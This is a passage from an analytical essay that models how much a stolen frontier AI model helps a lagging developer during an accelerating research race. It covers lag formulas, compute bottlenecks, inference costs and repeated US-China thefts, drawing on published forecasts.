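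The theft still helps the follower after the leader has regained its old lead. At *p* = 0.5, the follower is six months behind by the tenth month, but without the theft it would be 11 months behind. The theft has saved it five months of research, and at a steady pace it keeps that saving.

### If the pace keeps doubling

In a takeoff, the saving fades. Suppose the leader's pace doubles every *d* months and *p* stays the same. The thief's lag then moves towards

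settled lag = d × log2(1/p),

where log2(1/p) is the number of times *p* would have to double to reach 1. At *p* = 0.5 that number is one, so if the pace doubles every two months, the lag settles at two months. The size of the old lead doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does anything about the stolen model.

This happens because, when the pace of research doubles every two months, the leader has done about half of all its research in the past two months. A thief that has done half as much research as the leader is therefore where the leader was two months ago. The stolen model contains only research from before the theft, which soon becomes a tiny part of the total.

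Until the lag settles, its exact value once the thief has adapted the model is

lag = t − d × log2(1 + p(2^(t/d) − 2^(a/d))).

The table gives the lag in months for *p* = 0.5 and a pace that doubles every two months.

| Follower | After 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a model that works at once | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Steals a model and adapts it for two months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
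| Steals a model and adapts it for four months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Steals nothing and starts six months behind | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The slow adapter ends up behind the follower that steals nothing, because it stops its own research for four months while the leader's pace quadruples. A real thief would continue its own research during those months.

The last row assumes that a follower can move at half the leader's pace without the stolen model, which is generous. If a follower stays six months behind while the leader's pace doubles every two months, it is moving at an eighth of the leader's pace. If a stolen model raises *p* to a half and *p* stays there, the follower's lag settles at two months. If *p* falls back to an eighth, the lag returns to six. So a theft has a lasting effect only if it keeps *p* higher, or if the takeoff ends before the lag settles.

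Even a one-year takeoff may be too long for that. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that automated research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A pace that starts at today's level and doubles every 4.4 months would produce three years of progress in a year. With *p* at 0.5 and two months of adaptation, a thief that had been six months behind would finish that year 3.8 months behind. A follower that stole nothing and moved at half the leader's pace would be less than a month further back, at 4.6 months.

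Even after the thief's lag settles at a fixed number of months, the capability gap keeps doubling along with the leader's pace. If the pace doubles every two months, a thief that stays two months behind has 16 times as much research to catch up on in the tenth month as in the second.

### How fast might the pace double?

At *p* = 0.5, the settled lag equals the doubling time. Dean's multipliers imply that OpenBrain's pace doubles about every 1.7 months between April and August 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a slower rise. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, an average of about five months per doubling.

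On their numbers, though, the first doubling takes about nine months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the thief's lag in months would eventually shrink with the doubling time, even if *p* didn't change. This couldn't go on indefinitely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that each round of self-improvement takes some time, the generation time, and that ever faster growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten it. Training runs are an obvious obstacle, since Chan and colleagues say they can take three months or more.

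The steady-pace formula may still be the better guide to a theft in late 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough calculation that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index has made research about 9% more productive. That figure would have to be about 15% for progress to keep accelerating by itself. The 9% estimate is very uncertain and has been rising.

### A follower with weaker AI researchers

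The least realistic assumption so far is that *p* stays fixed. Once AI does most of the research, a follower's pace depends on how good its own AI is. As the follower falls behind, its AI becomes weaker than the leader's, and *p* falls.

An equation in Ord's paper removes the need for the assumption. If the pace of progress depends only on how capable the AI already is, the time to reach a given level is the sum of the times for all the small steps up to it. A thief with fewer chips takes the same steps more slowly. Let *q* be the thief's pace as a fraction of the leader's pace *when the leader had equally good AI*. At *q* = 0.5, each step takes the thief twice as long as it took the leader, so the total time also doubles, however sharply progress accelerates along the way.

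The lag is then (1 − q)t + qa, which is the steady-pace formula with *q* in place of *p*. If *q* is 0.5, adaptation takes two months and the old lead was six months, the leader regains that lead after 10 months, whether the takeoff is slow or fast, and the lead keeps growing. The thief's pace also falls relative to the leader's current pace. If the leader's pace doubles every two months, the thief moves at a quarter of it when it finishes adapting the model, and at about 6% of it eight months later.

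This version roughly matches *AI 2027*. With a *q* of 0.71 and one month of adaptation, the lag grows from 2.5 months at six months after the theft to 3.3 months at nine. In the scenario, DeepCent's lag is two months in August and three in November. DeepCent probably does slightly better than in the calculation because it keeps receiving OpenBrain's secrets until August.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) implies a shorter delay because it lets everyone's stock of chips grow. Gan, an economist, studies AI companies that race each other and doesn't discuss theft. But in his model, a thief with half the leader's chips is in the same position as a company that halves the share of its compute it spends on research. The leader takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures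 Project. With half the research compute, it would take 22.1 months, and by the same formula, with an eleventh it would take about 34. These delays are small relative to the shortage of compute because compute doubles every six months, so a slower project does more of its work with a larger stock. The figures apply to a thief only if its chip supply grows as fast as the leader's, which American export controls aim to prevent.

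The calculation also leaves out other factors that could help or hurt the thief. A follower has easier discoveries left to make than the leader does, which should raise its pace somewhat. The leader might also pause, as OpenBrain does in one ending of *AI 2027*, and the thief would then close the gap at its own speed. But a lead can come from more than the model. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes how a country could become impossible to catch if its AI earns money that pays for still better AI. Stealing the model wouldn't give the thief the customers and factories that already use it.

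### How much a shortage of chips slows research

In most models of AI research, the pace of research is proportional to some power of the available compute. Gan assumes a power of 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Douglas guesses that ten times the compute makes research five times faster, which implies a power of about 0.7. The simplest assumption is a power of 1, so half the compute gives half the pace.

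The power could be higher. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get 1.4 for the effect of research labour. If AI supplies all the labour, the number of researchers depends on compute, so the same power applies to compute. Economists usually assume a power of at most 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

The table uses the earlier example of a six-month lead and two months of adaptation, and assumes a steady pace. The results are the same in a takeoff if the fraction is *q*.

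| Power | Pace with half the chips | Old lead back after | Pace with an eleventh of the chips | Old lead back after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 15.7 months | 30% | 7.7 months |
| 0.7 | 62% | 12.4 months | 19% | 6.9 months |
| 1 | 50% | 10 months | 9% | 6.4 months |
| 1.4 | 38% | 8.4 months | 3% | 6.1 months |

If the thief has an eleventh of the chips, the leader regains its old lead in six to eight months, whichever exponent is right. The choice of exponent matters much more when the thief has half the chips, as DeepCent does.

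### Experiments or thinking?

AI research needs researchers to come up with ideas, and chips to test them. People have long disputed which of the two would limit automated research. If a company with millions of AI researchers could replace many of its experiments with careful thought, its research could speed up enormously. Otherwise, most of those researchers would be waiting for test results.

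The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and at 0 neither can replace the other.

Epoch AI has argued that a ceiling is likely, because such limits are common elsewhere in the economy. Its example is American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that if the same figure applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers with a fixed stock of chips could make progress only about six times faster than today.

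Forethought considers a ceiling that low implausible. Researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought points out that algorithms have kept improving over ten years in which the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models that the world has enough chips to run has fallen a lot, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This answers the objection that only experiments of that size count and that efficiency gains don't increase their number. Forethought puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of compute would probably hold back an intelligence explosion only in its later stages.

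Direct evidence on how easily thinking can replace compute is scarce and contradictory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all research compute alike, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means thinking could easily replace compute. When they instead counted how many experiments the companies could run at the size of their largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means thinking could hardly replace compute at all.

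Whitfill and Wu don't know which approach is right, and they had only 27 observations. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

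Newer work hasn't settled the question. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues called the evidence mixed. They said the limited data suggest a hard limit if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, likewise sees the main question as whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* largely agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that a few changes that help mainly at large scale may account for much of the measured progress.

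Companies could find out how the speed of their research depends on researchers and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

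### What the dispute means for a thief

A thief short of chips can't make up the shortage by replacing experiments with thinking, because AI researchers run on chips too. A thief with half the leader's chips can run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. In the formulas from Forethought and from Whitfill and Wu, halving both inputs halves the research effort, whichever input is scarcer.

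The dispute has a larger effect on how much the stolen model helps. Suppose the leader's AI does 1,000 times as much thinking as its human staff once did, with the same compute for experiments as before. The thief has half as many chips as the leader for both thinking and experiments. With a copy of the leader's model, the thief moves at half the leader's pace. The table shows the thief's pace if each of its chips produces only a tenth as much thinking as the leader's. It weights thinking and experiments equally, as Forethought does.

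| Elasticity | Basis | Pace with the leader's model | Pace with AI a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting only large experiments | 50% | 50% |
| About 0.7 | American manufacturing | 50% | 40% |
| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's range | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | High end of Forethought's range | 50% | 16% |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting all research compute | 50% | 5% |

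The stolen model doesn't speed up the thief's research at all if nothing can replace experiments, but it makes the thief about ten times faster if thinking replaces them easily. But the last column shows where the thief ends up once the leader's newer models are ten times as productive as the stolen one. A stolen model therefore helps research most in the conditions where its value fades fastest.

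A low elasticity also limits how fast the leader's research can go. If the limit is six times today's pace, a thief that falls two months behind has at most 12 months of work at today's pace to catch up on. In *AI 2027*, the same lag amounts to up to 50 months of such work.

A better model may also do work that a weaker one can't do at any speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how much research AI does per chip from how many research tasks still need a person. The paper leaves experiments aside, but the distinction matters for theft because a thief with few chips can run only a few copies of the stolen model, yet each copy can do every task that the leader's copies can. For a country short of experienced AI researchers, the added abilities could be worth more than the extra speed.

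### Models that cost a lot to run

Someone who steals a model's weights still has to pay to run the model. Ord therefore argued in February 2025 that securing weights would matter less if models came to need much more compute for each task. He softened this in October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), saying that securing weights would become "somewhat" less valuable.

Ord makes an exception for a thief that wants very good answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. It could afford to let even an expensive model think for a long time, and with longer thinking, more models would be good enough for its purpose. High running costs therefore offer the least protection against this kind of thief, which is the kind Hendrycks and colleagues most want to keep out.

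The argument is also weaker for a research race. If both sides need 100 times more compute per AI researcher, a thief with half the leader's chips can still run half as many researchers, so its relative pace doesn't fall. The extra compute matters when the thief can no longer run enough researchers to be useful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI needed as much compute to run as today's models. If it needed 100 times more, OpenAI could run 200,000, and a thief with an eleventh of the chips could run about 18,000, which is still more than the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. But the estimate could be ten times too high, in which case the thief could run only about 1,800.

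The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, which predates Ord's paper, applied the idea to states. If two countries hold the same stolen model, the one with more chips and power to run it could still outcompete the other. According to the post, a model that relies on long thinking for its ability may also be smaller, and so easier to steal.

Since then, running AI has taken up much more of the compute that companies use for research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't say how large the share had become, but the growth supports Ord's general point that a thief needs many chips to get the full benefit of a model, even before training the next one.

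### If each side steals from the other

The calculations so far involve a single theft, but Greenblatt expects several, by both China and the United States. His *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, written shortly after DeepSeek's breakthrough, argues that good Chinese models shouldn't change forecasts much, because China would probably have stolen the American ones anyway. If a Chinese company took the lead and kept its models secret, he expects the United States would steal them.

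He thinks security will improve too slowly to protect the most important early models. A model that makes research labour ten times more productive would have protection no better than level 3 on RAND's scale, so a state that wanted it could easily take it. A model better than the top human experts might have level 4 protection, and a rival would probably steal it too. He expects security to hold only well beyond that point, partly because AI would be helping to improve it.

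That leaves three differences between the countries: compute, adaptation time, and how well each uses its AI. Greenblatt considers compute the most important, because AI can help with the other two. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-2 helps DeepCent get its mixture of chips working well.

Repeated theft can keep even a slow thief fairly close to the leader. Suppose research moves at a steady pace, the thief steals a new model every six months, and adapting each one takes two months. A thief at half the leader's pace would be two months behind each time it finished adapting a model, and five months behind just before it finished the next. At 9% of the leader's pace, the lag would range from two months to about seven and a half. Once security stopped the thefts, the lag would grow as it does after a single theft. On Greenblatt's account, the thefts would stop when AI was already better than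 the best human experts, so the chips each side owned at that point would matter a great deal.

Greenblatt concludes that export controls are particularly important, and that they must cover chips for running models as well as chips for training them. A rival that steals its models needs fewer chips for large training runs. If controls only made such training difficult, the rival could still run millions of AI researchers.

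He still wants better security, though he thinks strong Chinese companies make it look somewhat less appealing and politically harder to achieve. He also expects such companies to adapt stolen models and secrets faster. Under the steady-pace formula, fast adaptation is most worrying when a rival already has nearly enough chips.

One commenter on the post asked which of two rival countries would win a violent conflict if both had the same superintelligent AI, but one had ten times the compute and a fifth as many drones. These calculations measure only how quickly each side improves its AI, so they can't be used to predict the winner.
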